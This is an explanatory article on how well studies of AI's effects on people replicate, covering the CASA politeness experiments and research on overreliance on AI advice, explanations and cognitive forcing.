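# Replicability of human-participant studies of AI's effects

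## What it means to replicate a study of AI's effect on people

Researchers usually run experiments with human participants to learn how AI systems affect people, such as whether a chatbot can change someone's vote or make a programmer faster. Replicating such an experiment means running it again with new participants to see whether the result recurs. A single experiment can give a misleading result by chance. It also tests one AI system on one group of people at one time, though readers often cite the result as a fact about AI in general. Researchers outside the original teams have repeated few of these experiments.

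Suppose a team recruits 200 adults through an online platform and gives everyone the same 20 questions about everyday medicine. Software picks 100 of them at random to answer with a chatbot open in a side window, and the other 100 answer alone. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, on average, in age, schooling, patience, prior knowledge and everything else except the chatbot. The people who answer alone are the control group. Their results are used to estimate how the chatbot users would have done without it, which nobody can observe. The outcome measure is the number of correct answers.

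Suppose the control group averages 11 correct answers and the chatbot group 13. Whether two extra answers is a lot depends on how much scores vary from person to person, so researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of one person's score from the average. If the standard deviation is 4, the effect size is 2/4 = 0.5. This ratio is called Cohen's d. Hedges' g is the same ratio with a correction for small samples, in which d is slightly too high; with 200 people the correction is under half a percent. Neither measure has a unit, so researchers can compare an effect on quiz scores with an effect on completion times. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers that compared people working with generative AI against people working alone, and found an average g of 0.53, close to the 0.5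 in this example.

Because the difference is divided by the standard deviation, the effect size also depends on how much participants' scores vary. If a more mixed group had a standard deviation of 5, the same two extra answers would give an effect size of 0.4, even though the chatbot had helped exactly as much.

### Reproduction, replication and generalization

A second researcher could ask the team for its file of 200 scores, rerun the analysis and check whether the result is again 0.5. This is reproduction, which Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, define as getting the same result from the same analysis of the same data. Reproduction can catch a coding error, but it can't show whether the original 200 people were unusual by chance, because it involves no new participants.

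In a direct replication, the researcher recruits 200 new people from the same platform and keeps the questions, the chatbot and the analysis the same. In a conceptual replication, the researcher tests the same idea another way. For example, participants might read a description of a sick relative and decide, with or without the chatbot, whether to call an ambulance, and doctors would grade the decisions.

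A finding generalizes if the benefit also appears among nurses, in Portuguese, or with another company's chatbot. Repeating the study with nurses is therefore both a replication and a test of generalization. If the repeat fails, the original result may still be sound for the people it came from. These definitions follow the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), which the US Congress requested. The report fixed its definitions because scientists were using the words in conflicting ways, as they still do.

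*Beyond Advocacy* (Liang, Marriott and Purchase, 2026) proposes describing a replication by whether its experiment, data, participants and analysis are identical to the original's, similar or different, rather than relying on labels. Under this scheme, a direct replication has an identical experiment, participants and analysis, and data of the same form with new values. Few real studies meet this definition. *Replication Studies* (Liang, Marriott and Purchase, 2026) later applied a finer version of the scheme to 86 replication studies of how people read charts and other visualisations, and every one that collected new data also changed something else. "Direct" is therefore a matter of degree, and knowing what a replication changed is more useful than knowing its label.

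### The treatment is a served model

In a drug trial, the treatment is a compound that a later team can order again. The treatment in the invented experiment is the whole system that answers in the side window. It includes the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), a system prompt (standing instructions that the user normally does not see), settings such as how much randomness goes into each answer, safety filters, and the provider's own software. Participants interact only with this combination, called the served model.

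The researcher controls only some of these layers. Commercial services add hidden instructions and guardrails and can change them without notice, as *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) points out. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) adds that researchers often have little say over when a provider updates or withdraws a model. A chatbot that answered a question about dosage in March might by October tell people to see a doctor instead, even though its name is the same. Even with every layer frozen, the same question can draw different answers, so people in the chatbot group do not all get quite the same treatment. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) counts this variation among the reasons why replication is especially hard in this field.

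Anyone repeating the study must therefore decide which chatbot to use, and the choice depends on the original claim. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, discuss a similar choice for a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as its stimulus. A replication today could use Obama or the current president, but if the original claim was about Obama, it has to use Obama. Likewise, if the invented team claimed that one particular chatbot helped, a replication has to use the same version of that chatbot. If the team claimed that chatbots help people answer medical questions, a current chatbot is a fair test, and a null result counts against the claim. Gipiškis and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, would not base the broader claim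 on a single study, because they hold that a study provides evidence about one specific configuration of people, task, setting and AI system.

Suppose another team repeats the experiment eighteen months later. It uses a chatbot with the same name, but the provider has since upgraded it. The team recruits students because they are easy to reach, and writes 20 new questions because the old ones are on the web. The chatbot group again averages 13, but the control group averages 12.2. With the same standard deviation of 4, the effect size is 0.2.

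Chance could explain this difference. With 100 people in each group, the first result is compatible with a true effect between about 0.2 and 0.8, and the second with one between just below zero and about 0.5. By the usual convention, the first result is statistically significant and the second is not. Yet two runs of the same experiment would differ by at least this much about one time in seven. For this reason, the National Academies warn against counting a replication as successful only when both studies reach significance.

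If the drop is real, the upgraded model may have caused it, perhaps by being more cautious about medicine. The students may know more than the first participants did, which leaves the chatbot less to add, or the new questions may be easier. Eighteen months on, more people also have a chatbot on their phone, and some of the control group may have secretly used one. Gipiškis and colleagues list this sort of contamination among the threats to such trials. The chatbot group scored 13 both times, so the whole drop comes from the control group, which suggests that the cause is the students' knowledge, the easier questions or the secret chatbot use. But the model may still have contributed, because better-informed students with a less helpful chatbot could also score 13.

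The two results alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. To isolate the model's effect, a team would have to randomly assign people to the old or new version in a single experiment, with the same questions for everyone. That would be possible only if the provider still offered the old version.

### How often social-science findings replicate

Replication rates in ordinary social science, where no company updates the treatment between studies, can serve as a baseline. Tyner and colleagues retested 274 claims from 164 papers in psychology, economics, business, education, political science and sociology, published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, paid for the work.

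Tyner and colleagues designed their project to guard against the usual complaint that a replication failed because it was done badly. They drew papers at random and matched them with research teams that had the relevant expertise. The teams obtained the original materials where they could. Independent reviewers, joined by one of the original authors if one agreed, criticised each plan before the work began, and the teams preregistered the approved plans by filing them publicly with a time stamp. The teams collected new data for 98 of the papers and used existing data that the original authors had not used for the other 66. The samples were generally larger than the originals, with a median of 545 against 206. The typical test had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one first reported.

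A claim counted as replicated if the new result was statistically significant and showed the same pattern as the original. By that standard, 151 of the 274 claims replicated (55.1%), as did 80.8 of the 164 papers (49.3%). The paper count is fractional because each paper counted once, with its weight split equally among its claims, so each claim from a paper with three counted as a third. For example, if three of four claims from one paper replicate and the only claim from another does not, the rate is 60% by claims but 37.5% by papers, the average of 75% and zero. In the actual project, the rate was higher by claims because papers with more retested claims tended to do better. The paper figure is safer to quote because claims from the same paper often replicate or fail together.

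Most of the papers that did not replicate showed no significant effect when retested, but about a tenth of all the papers gave a significant result in the opposite direction. Effects were also smaller in the replications, with the median correlation falling from 0.25 to 0.10 on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. For an experiment with two equal groups, this corresponds to a fall in d from about 0.5 to about 0.2, the same drop as in the invented example. Some of this drop was bound to happen because Tyner and colleagues retested only positive results, which include a disproportionate number of effects that came out large by luck.

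The rate also depends on what counts as success. Across 13 measures it ran from 28.6% to 74.8%. Under the strictest, a replication succeeded if the original estimate fell within the margin of error of the new one. Under the most generous, it succeeded if the old and new data combined gave a significant result, so the original result counted towards its own confirmation. A rate of about half is also not obviously bad. *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?*, a reply to the project, argues that nobody can call a rate low without first saying what rate would be acceptable, and Tyner and colleagues accept that the best rate is unknown. If a positive finding from a respectable journal has not yet been retested, it has roughly even odds of coming out significant again, and the effect will probably be smaller when it does.

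A failed retest does not prove the original wrong, since the new study can miss a real effect or differ from the old one in a way nobody noticed. A retest can also succeed when the original result has been misinterpreted. If the chatbot group in the invented example did better only because the side window made people spend longer on each question, the result would keep replicating and people could still misread its cause.

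### Failed replications and missing ones

No comparable rate seems to exist for studies of AI's effects on people. Estimating one would require rerunning a random sample of those studies, which no published project appears to have done.

The nearest figure comes from the 86 visualisation studies. Liang and colleagues found that 47.7% reported results consistent with the original, 34.9% partly consistent and 17.4% not consistent. But those studies are about charts, and researchers chose which findings to revisit. Studies by independent teams also contradicted the original more often (23.3%) than studies that shared an author with it (3.8%).

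The 420 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled are much closer in subject, but their average result of 0.53 is not a replication rate, and many of the individual findings could still fail to replicate. About 93% of the variation among the results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them. The same researchers' 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI and an almost entirely separate set of papers, so its similar average of 0.64 is somewhat reassuring. However, both analyses rely on published studies, and the newer one shows signs that small studies may be inflating the result.

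In *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins reports reading hundreds of these experiments and finding small samples, almost no preregistration, and open data in fewer than one paper in ten. These are good reasons to worry, but they are one reader's impressions, and they describe how researchers did the studies, not what happened when somebody repeated them. There is not yet a measured failure rate to support the claim that studies of AI's effects "often fail to replicate", so it has to be checked one case at a time.

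A missing replication is easy to mistake for a failed one, but only a failed one provides new data that point away from the original claim. Missing replications are very common in the fields closest to this one. Mack, Berens and colleagues (2026), in *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy*, searched 13 publication venues for repeats of user studies on topics such as passwords and phishing. They found 24 papers in ten years, none of them an exact repeat. In an older count of research on how people use computers, cited in *Initiating and Replicating the Observations of Interactional Properties by User Studies* (2025), 28 of 891 papers from 2008 to 2010, or 3.1%, dealt with replicating earlier results.

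When a study has no reported replication, perhaps the usual reason is that nobody has tried. Sometimes a team has tried but not reported the attempt separately. The National Academies believe this happens a lot, because scientists often repeat a result as the first step of their next experiment. Other times a team is ready but can't go ahead. One group in the project of Tyner and colleagues had an approved plan to recruit participants in person in hotels, but then the pandemic closed the hotels. In studies of AI, the provider may also have retired the model, which makes a direct replication impossible. Researchers can then only test the idea on a different system.

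## Politeness toward computers: an effect that later studies did not find

In one of the oldest experiments on how people treat computers, Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, and colleagues tested in the early 1990s whether people are polite to them. They concluded that people are, and much of the later research on chatbots, robots and voice assistants builds on that conclusion. Researchers who repeated the experiment with smartphones, robots and desktop computers mostly found no such politeness. The original program was simple enough for anyone to rebuild today, and no company had updated it in the meantime, so either the participants had changed or the first result was misleading.

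### The experiment and the theory

Reeves and Nass (1996) explain the idea with a phone call. If the people who wrote a book rang to ask how you liked it, you would probably say it was fine. If somebody else asked, you might be more critical. Nass wanted to know whether people are also less critical of a computer when they evaluate it on that same computer.

In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) reran the experiment from the original script. Each participant sat alone at a computer that displayed 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. The experimenter said that the program chose the facts to suit each person, but everyone got the same 20. Participants then took a 12-question multiple-choice test, and the program marked the same 8 answers correct for everyone. It also displayed praise for its own teaching,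 which gave participants an opinion they could politely agree with. The program never used the word "I" and had no voice, name or picture to suggest a person.

Participants then rated the session on 21 items, such as how helpful, friendly or fair it had been. In the original study, ten Stanford undergraduates gave their ratings on the computer they had just used, ten on an identical computer in another room and ten on paper. Ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one. They also varied less on the same computer, which the researchers took as a sign that participants were telling white lies. A second experiment gave the same pattern.

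The reported statistics imply an effect size of about 1.6, compared with a median of about 0.5 for the original studies in the large replication project by Tyner and colleagues. The estimate is also very imprecise because each group had ten people. The true effect could have been anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.6.

Nass et al. (1996) called the theory behind these experiments "computers are social actors", or CASA. It holds that people apply to computers the social rules they use with one another, even if they don't believe the machine has feelings. According to Reeves and Nass, human brains evolved in a world where only living things behaved socially, so people react to social cues automatically, whatever they consciously think about the source.

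If that is right, experience with computers should make no difference. Nass (1992), in *Computers Are Social Actors*, told a Stanford seminar that even "computer-sophisticated" people responded this way. Reeves and Nass later claimed that the response held for every group they had tested. Thirty years is too short for the brain to evolve to lose this response, so the theory predicts that the experiment should still produce the effect.

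### Phones, robots and a desktop computer

In 2018, researchers at the University of Würzburg repeated the politeness experiment with smartphones. A phone presented 20 facts about Canada to 108 people, tested them and displayed praise for its teaching. They then rated it on that phone, on another phone supplied by the researchers or on their own phone. Ratings from the first two groups, the closest match to the original comparison, did not differ significantly. People gave lower ratings on their own phones, and the researchers concluded that phones elicit politeness too. But these people may have given lower ratings because they were comparing the borrowed phone with their own. Heyselaar lists this study among those that replicated the CASA effect, although it found no significant difference in the comparison closest to Nass's.

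The entry *Are People Polite to Computers?* in FORRT's online register of replications lists one replication of Nass's 1999 write-up of the experiments, Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020), and marks it as failed. Leichtmann and Nitsch had 107 students at a German military university chat for about a minute and a half with Pepper, a humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled. Pepper, a different robot or a tablet then asked the students to rate Pepper and the conversation. On a five-point scale, Pepper's likability averaged 3.05 when Pepper asked, 2.78 when the other robot asked and 3.09 when the tablet asked. Neither these differences nor those in the ratings of the conversation's quality were significant.

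"Failed" is a little strong for this result, because the study could easily have missed a real effect of moderate size. The gap between the two robots corresponds to an effect size of 0.41, with a margin of error from just below zero to 0.88. The tablet result is harder to reconcile with politeness, because people who were flattering Pepper directly should have been franker with a tablet.

Heyselaar's 2023 study is much closer to the original. It used a desktop computer, the same script and the same 21 items, and left out only the paper group. The 132 participants came from a Dutch university. Ratings averaged 5.7 on both the same computer and the other one. The effect size was −0.03, with a margin of error from about −0.37 to 0.31, which rules out anything near the original 1.6. The study also did not find the original's difference in how much the answers varied.

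Heyselaar calls this a direct replication, and it is about as direct as one can be after 30 years. But the computer was modern, and the participants were students in the Netherlands, so the facts about American culture were now about a foreign country.

### Why the effect did not come back

The first result may have been a false positive, or a small effect that chance made look large. With ten people in each group, a difference is statistically significant only if the effect size is above roughly 0.9, so any significant result will look large even if the true effect is tiny. Nass's team did find the effect twice, which chance alone would rarely produce. But the same laboratory ran both experiments, so any quirk of its procedure could have affected both.

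A second possibility is that the later studies missed a real effect. This is plausible for the phone and robot studies, but much less so for the desktop study, at least if the effect was ever as large as Nass reported. The desktop study could still have missed a small effect. If the true effect size is 0.2, Heyselaar's study had about a one in five chance of detecting it, and a study would need around 800 people to have a good chance.

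The later studies may also have measured politeness badly. Heyselaar points out that people now tend to assume computers share data through the cloud. Participants in the other room may have thought the first computer would receive their answers, and so been polite in both rooms. The averages fit this explanation fairly well. Ratings given on the same computer barely changed between the two studies (5.6 and 5.7), while ratings given on the other computer rose from 4.5 to 5.7. If people had simply stopped being polite, the same-computer ratings would probably have fallen. However, the averages would look the same if the Dutch students just liked the program more, or if the ten Stanford students in the other room happened to be harsh.

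Heyselaar prefers the explanation that people changed. In the early 1990s few homes had internet access, and a computer that commented on someone's performance was a novelty. Heyselaar argues that people treat a technology socially while it is new and stop once they are used to it. In earlier studies, people responded socially to technologies that Heyselaar counts as new (a car navigation voice in 2005, the Alexa voice assistant and a lost robot in 2016), but not to those Heyselaar counts as familiar (a text chatbot in 2003 and robots in 2021).

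I̶t is hard to see why a chatbot was familiar in 2003 when a robot was still new in 2016.

Without a separate measure of novelty, this account can fit almost any result. Leichtmann and Nitsch's study is also hard to reconcile with it. Only 5 of their 107 participants had been in a robot experiment before, so if novelty produces politeness, talking to Pepper should have produced a strong effect.

A better experiment could separate these explanations. It would include two groups who rate the same human tutor, one giving its ratings to the tutor in person and the other giving them to a stranger. If the questionnaire did not detect politeness even toward a human, a null result for computers would be weak evidence that people are not polite to them. None of the studies described here included such a check. The experiment would also need two visibly unconnected computers and several hundred participants,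 ranging from complete newcomers to daily users. If the first result was a false positive, no group should be polite to the computer. If familiarity reduces politeness, newcomers should be polite at first and become less so with practice.

Until someone runs it, the simplest explanation seems to be that the first result was inflated or false, since this accounts for the desktop, phone and robot results without further assumptions. The words "no longer" in Heyselaar's title imply that the effect was once real, which a null result in 2022 cannot show.

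### What the age data add

A follow-up, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, provides the best evidence that people changed. Adults aged 18 to 29 showed no effect, but older adults did, particularly those aged 43 to 51. The students Nass tested would be around 50 now, at or just past the top of that range. So the effect may have been real for their generation but absent in the next one.

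The follow-up gives familiarity as the likely cause, but a comparison of age groups at one point in time can't establish that. People in their forties have used computers for longer than many of the younger participants have been alive, so "familiarity" would have to mean something narrower, such as growing up with machines that talk. Older people may also be more courteous in general, and when researchers compare several age bands, one can stand out by chance. Testing today's 25-year-olds again in 20 years would help separate age from generation, and a new sample of people in their forties could show much sooner whether the result holds.

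Research on chatbots gives the familiarity account mixed support. In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed a simulated chatbot to 1,530 American adults. Those aged 18 to 26 found it less human-like and trusted it less than older people did. But adding speech to the text made it seem more human to all generations. If young people had become less responsive to social cues, speech should have affected them less, and there was no sign that it did. Older adults also don't treat computers just like people. In *Agency beliefs, interaction, and performance when learning with computers*, they worked more slowly and less accurately on a shared task when they believed their partner was a computer.

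### Where the theory stands

The politeness experiment is only one test of CASA. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 146 studies that compared how people respond to an artificial partner, such as a robot or a chatbot, and to a human who performs equally well. People were clearly less generous and helpful toward the artificial partner (an effect size of −0.65) and less concerned about treating it morally (−0.38). They also found it less likable and less competent. But they relied on it (−0.02) and adapted to it (0.00) about as much as they did with a human.

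This is evidence against the claim that people treat computers just as they treat each other. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) had already found that people tried harder to impress a "human" interviewer than a computer one. The similar levels of trust are weaker support for CASA than they look, since someone can rely on a calculator as much as on an accountant without feeling any social obligation to the calculator.

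Zhou and colleagues found no robust sign that responses depended on participants' age or on the year of publication. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people changed, because the analysis compared the average ages of whole samples, most of them young. The studies date from 2003 onwards, so the analysis has no data from the years when Nass was working. It also includes no studies of generative AI.

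Researchers still cite the original finding as settled. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (2026), a study of conversations with AI, says CASA research "established" that people apply politeness norms to computers.

### Temporal validity

The political scientist Kevin Munger uses the term temporal validity for how well a finding generalizes to later dates, as opposed to other people or tasks. A finding with low temporal validity can be correct when published and wrong five years later, whereas a false positive was wrong from the start. A failed replication decades later can't by itself distinguish the two, so it remains unclear whether the politeness finding was a false positive or stopped being true.

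For chatbots, the relevant period may be weeks or months. Heyselaar describes an experiment in which people talked to a chatbot repeatedly over three weeks. They were enthusiastic at first, but their ratings of its likability, its believability and their intimacy with it fell with each conversation. Similarly, children who learned from robot tutors had an early advantage over those taught in the ordinary way, but it had shrunk after three weeks. Most of the studies that Zhou and colleagues pooled had only a single session, so they mostly captured the early stage.

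*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) accepts Heyselaar's result for desktop computers but predicts that CASA will hold for chatbots, at least for now, because they are "still emerging" and give richer social cues. By 2026, however, many people had used chatbots for more than three years, so whether chatbots were still emerging depended on the user. A revised version of the theory, which *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) summarises, makes a more useful prediction. It holds that experienced users gradually develop separate habits for machines, which replace the ones they borrowed from dealing with people. Social responses would then change with practice but not necessarily disappear.

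Experience also affects who takes part, since some people who are used to AI refuse to work without it. It also limits how much preserving a model helps with replication. If a team reruns a 2023 chatbot experiment in 2027 with exactly the same model, its participants may have had four more years of practice. The team could randomly assign people to an old or a new model, but it could not return them to an earlier level of experience. Researchers can record how long and how often each participant has used chatbots, and follow some of the same people for several months. A later team could then compare its participants with people in the first study who had similar experience.

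## Explanations and overreliance on AI advice

The conflicting results on politeness came from different decades, so the participants may have changed. Studies of how people use AI advice have produced conflicting results within about five years. Many of them examine overreliance, which means accepting advice when it is wrong. The AI did not change between these studies, because the researchers fixed its answers in advance and, in several experiments, made them up. The remaining possible explanations are the tasks, procedures and measures, which differ a great deal between experiments.

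### Explanations, forced pauses and mazes

By 2021, several experiments had found that explanations mostly failed to help people reject bad AI advice. An AI that recommends refusing a loan might, for example, list the applicant's debts as the reason, so that the person in charge can overrule it if the reason is poor. According to the summary of these experiments by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) in *To Trust or to Think*, people who received wrong advice made worse decisions than people with no AI, whether or not the advice came with an explanation. Some experiments found more overreliance with explanations, apparently because people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent.

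Buçinca and colleagues suspected that people rarely check each recommendation and settle on a general rule about whether to follow the AI. They tried to interrupt this habit with "cognitive forcing functions", a term from medicine for tools such as checklists that make a doctor stop and think. In the study, 199 American crowdworkers looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour, choosing from about ten options each time. A simulated AI made suggestions, but it missed the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the meals. Participants in the ordinary versions saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away, while those in the forcing versions first had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer.

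When the AI was wrong, people picked the ingredient it had wrongly named 64% of the time in the ordinary versions and 48% of the time with forcing. On the same meals, people found the right ingredient 8% of the time in the ordinary versions, 27% with forcing and 49% with no AI. For the whole decision, ingredient and substitute together, overreliance was 30% in the ordinary versions and 26% with forcing, which is not a significant difference. Every version with AI included an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether explanations are better than bare suggestions.

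In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) did make that comparison. They argued that people weigh the effort of doing a task or checking the AI against the ease of accepting its answer. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task. In their view, earlier experiments did not show this effect because reading the explanation took about as much work as answering unaided.

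They tested the idea by asking participants which of a maze's four exits was the real one. The simulated AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Half the participants saw only its answer, and half also saw its route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the route ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it could catch the mistake without solving the maze. In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no difference to overreliance in small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25), but reduced it in large ones (50 by 50). The researchers had predicted an effect in the medium mazes too. In later experiments, overreliance fell further when the explanation was easier to check, and also fell when correct answers earned more money. The five experiments had 731 participants in all.

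This is good evidence that explanations can work, but the maze is a favourable case because a line through a wall is easy to spot. A chatbot's explanation of a wrong legal answer may be fluent and contain no error that is as easy to see.

### Rejecting good advice along with bad

Forcing helped people on the meals the AI got wrong but did not improve their results overall. They made the best possible choice on 33% of all meals with forcing and 35% without, so they must have done slightly worse on the meals the AI got right. The published averages imply that they found the main source of carbohydrate in those meals about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without.

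A warning about AI advice can reduce overreliance and also make people less accurate. Suppose there are 100 questions with two possible answers each, and the AI is right on 80. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad accepts 90% of it. They accept 72 of the 80 right answers and reject 2 of the 20 wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong answer leaves them with the right one, so they score 74. If a warning makes them more suspicious and they accept only 70% of the advice, they accept 56 right answers and reject 6 wrong ones, and score 62. Overreliance, measured as the share of wrong advice they accept, falls from 90% to 70%, but they make 12 more mistakes. Whether a researcher would recommend the warning therefore depends on whether they measured overreliance or accuracy.

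If *p* is the AI's accuracy and *a* is the share of advice accepted, the expected score is *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*). When the AI is right more than half the time, this score rises with *a*, so accepting less advice regardless of its quality lowers accuracy. If the AI gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, a warning helps only if acceptance of wrong advice falls by more than four times as many percentage points as acceptance of right advice. For example, if acceptance fell from 90% to 50% for wrong advice and from 90% to 80% for right advice, the person would gain 8 correct answers, lose 8 and still score 74.

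Rejecting bad advice improves accuracy less when a task has more than two options, because people can still choose another wrong answer. In the forcing versions of the meal task, people who rejected the AI's wrong ingredient picked another wrong one about half the time.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off with a real face-recognition model. In three preregistered experiments, participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with advice that was right on 92.5% of pairs. In the first experiment (80 people), participants either saw the advice automatically or could ask for it. Those who could ask did so on about a quarter of the pairs, and then followed the advice more often than those who saw it automatically. In the second (77 people), participants always saw the advice but could ask for a score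 of how similar the faces were. Those who asked tended to be doubtful already, and followed the advice less. Neither option significantly affected overall accuracy.

In the third experiment, 86 people judged some pairs with the advice in view from the start. On other pairs they answered first and saw the advice only if it contradicted them. The percentages that Kokje and colleagues report correspond to these counts:

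| | Advice always shown | Advice shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| **AI wrong (258 decisions)** | | |
| Saw the advice | 258 | 192 |
| Accepted it | 73 (28% of those shown) | 31 (16% of those shown) |
| Final answer matched the AI's mistake | 73 (28% of all) | 97 (38% of all) |
| **AI right (3,182 decisions)** | | |
| Saw the advice | 3,182 | 338 |
| Accepted it | 2,990 (94% of those shown) | 200 (59% of those shown) |
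| Final answer matched the AI's | 2,990 (94% of all) | 3,044 (96% of all) |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed or selective advice can reduce overreliance, but that people then also reject more good advice. The table supports this if one counts only the advice that people saw. But people in the right-hand column saw advice only when they already disagreed with it, which is when they were least likely to accept it. Counting every decision reverses both results, because their final answers matched the AI's mistakes more often and its right answers slightly more often. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between selective advice (93.2%) and constant advice (92.3%).

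The table also shows that when people answered first, they made the AI's mistake on their own in 66 of the 258 decisions, or 26%. So most of the 28% apparent overreliance when advice was always in view may have been mistakes that people would have made anyway. The numbers are small, since each person saw only three wrong suggestions in each condition.

Accuracy isn't always the right measure either. Kokje and colleagues point out that extra scepticism may be worthwhile at passport control, despite its drawbacks, because the stakes are high. Readers can judge this only if a study reports both kinds of error.

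### When people answer first

Researchers differ on whether a mistake that someone would have made alone counts as overreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured how well people separate good advice from bad. Ten compared only the advice with the final answer, so they counted a mistake as overreliance even if the person would have made it alone. Two classified each outcome by whether the AI's influence had helped or harmed. The other ten used measures that require the answer people gave before seeing the advice, so researchers can calculate how often people keep a right answer when the AI contradicts it, and how often they give up a wrong answer when the AI is right. In Kokje's third experiment these rates were 84% and 59%. People switched to the AI's answer far more often when it was right (59%) than when it was wrong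 (16%), so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad.

Thirteen of the 22 experiments reported overreliance, but only eight reported underreliance, the rejection of good advice. An experiment that reported only overreliance would have counted the suspicious person in the example above as a success.

The measures that use a first answer have a drawback, because answering first is one of the forcing techniques that Buçinca and colleagues tested. Twenty of the 22 experiments used this two-step procedure, so much of the recent evidence on explanations and other aids comes from people who had already committed to an answer.

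Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, tested whether it matters if people answer before seeing an AI's advice. They asked 300 people on the crowdwork platform Prolific to imagine working in a university's student support office. Participants read the records of 15 real students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI also made predictions, which were wrong for four of the students. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the AI's prediction immediately or after giving their own answer, and with or without the three facts that best supported it. Answering first increased overreliance. Explanations raised reported trust only among people who answered first, so a result about explanations from one procedure may not hold under the other.

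This was at most a failed conceptual replication of Buçinca's result. Spillner and colleagues' task concerned students instead of meals and offered two options instead of about ten. They also tested answering first on its own, whereas Buçinca's main result pools it with two other techniques, the delay and the button. The three techniques did not differ significantly in Buçinca's data, but with so few people using each one, the study could easily have missed a real difference. With only two options, people will also often make the same mistake as the AI on their own, and the advice then confirms it.

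Earlier comparisons favoured answering before seeing the AI's advice. Spillner and colleagues' *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people who answered first made better decisions than people who got an explanation. It also cites a study of veterinary radiologists who agreed with the AI less often when they answered first. Less agreement is an improvement only if the AI was wrong in the cases where they disagreed.

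Other tests of forcing have also given mixed results. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing techniques failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The techniques worked especially badly for people low in "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. This gives some support, from a different task, to Buçinca and colleagues' finding that forcing helped such people less.

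Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing with generative AI. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task along with its draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most. Questions about what would happen if a step changed reduced it less, although participants found them more helpful, and using both kinds together may have been no better than using one. Ghosh and colleagues cite Buçinca's study as evidence that overreliance falls when people have to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, but none of the three forcing versions in that study required this. The term "cognitive forcing" now covers so many procedures that the claim that it works is hard to confirm or refute.

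### Questionnaires and long runs of questions

Some studies don't measure reliance and only ask people how much they trust the AI. Spillner and colleagues measured both and found only a weak correlation. Answering first had no direct effect on reported trust, even though it changed how often people accepted wrong advice. From the questionnaire alone, the team would have concluded that answering first made little difference. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) also reports no significant effect on questionnaire trust when people worked through a complex decision in steps. People who knew more about language models reported more trust, so the score could change with different participants even if the AI and the procedure stayed the same.

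Trust ratings still carry some information. In the meal task, people who reported more trust did worse when the AI was wrong. But a high rating can mean either that someone has correctly recognised a good system or that they have stopped checking, and researchers need behavioural data to tell which.

The length of a study may also affect overreliance. Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, listed earlier experiments in which participants answered between 20 and 50 similar questions. They suspected that people get tired or bored over so many questions and stop checking the AI's advice. To test this, they had 47 participants read 50 short biographies and guess the occupation of each person described, with help from a simple statistical model. They put one wrong suggestion in every block of five to track overreliance over time.

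Overreliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block in three of the four groups. Among people who completed the study in one sitting without explanations, the fitted rate rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last. People also spent less time on each question as they went on. The same person could therefore appear more careful in a 15-question study than in a 50-question one.

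Boredom is only one possible cause, since people may also come to trust an AI that is usually right. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the two by giving half the participants ten short sessions at least an hour apart. This made no clear difference. An analysis of each person's average found no significant effect, while an analysis by block found more overreliance in the short-session group, contrary to the researchers' expectation. Some participants complained about the number of sessions, so the shorter format may have been no less tiresome. The study had 47 people in four groups, which is too few to settle the question.

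The number of mazes each person did also complicates the maze result. People given large mazes did half as many as people given small or medium ones, because each took longer. Comparing people with and without a highlighted route is still fair for mazes of the same size, since both groups did the same number. But part of the difference in results between large and medium mazes could come from people doing fewer large ones.

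### The average of 420 papers

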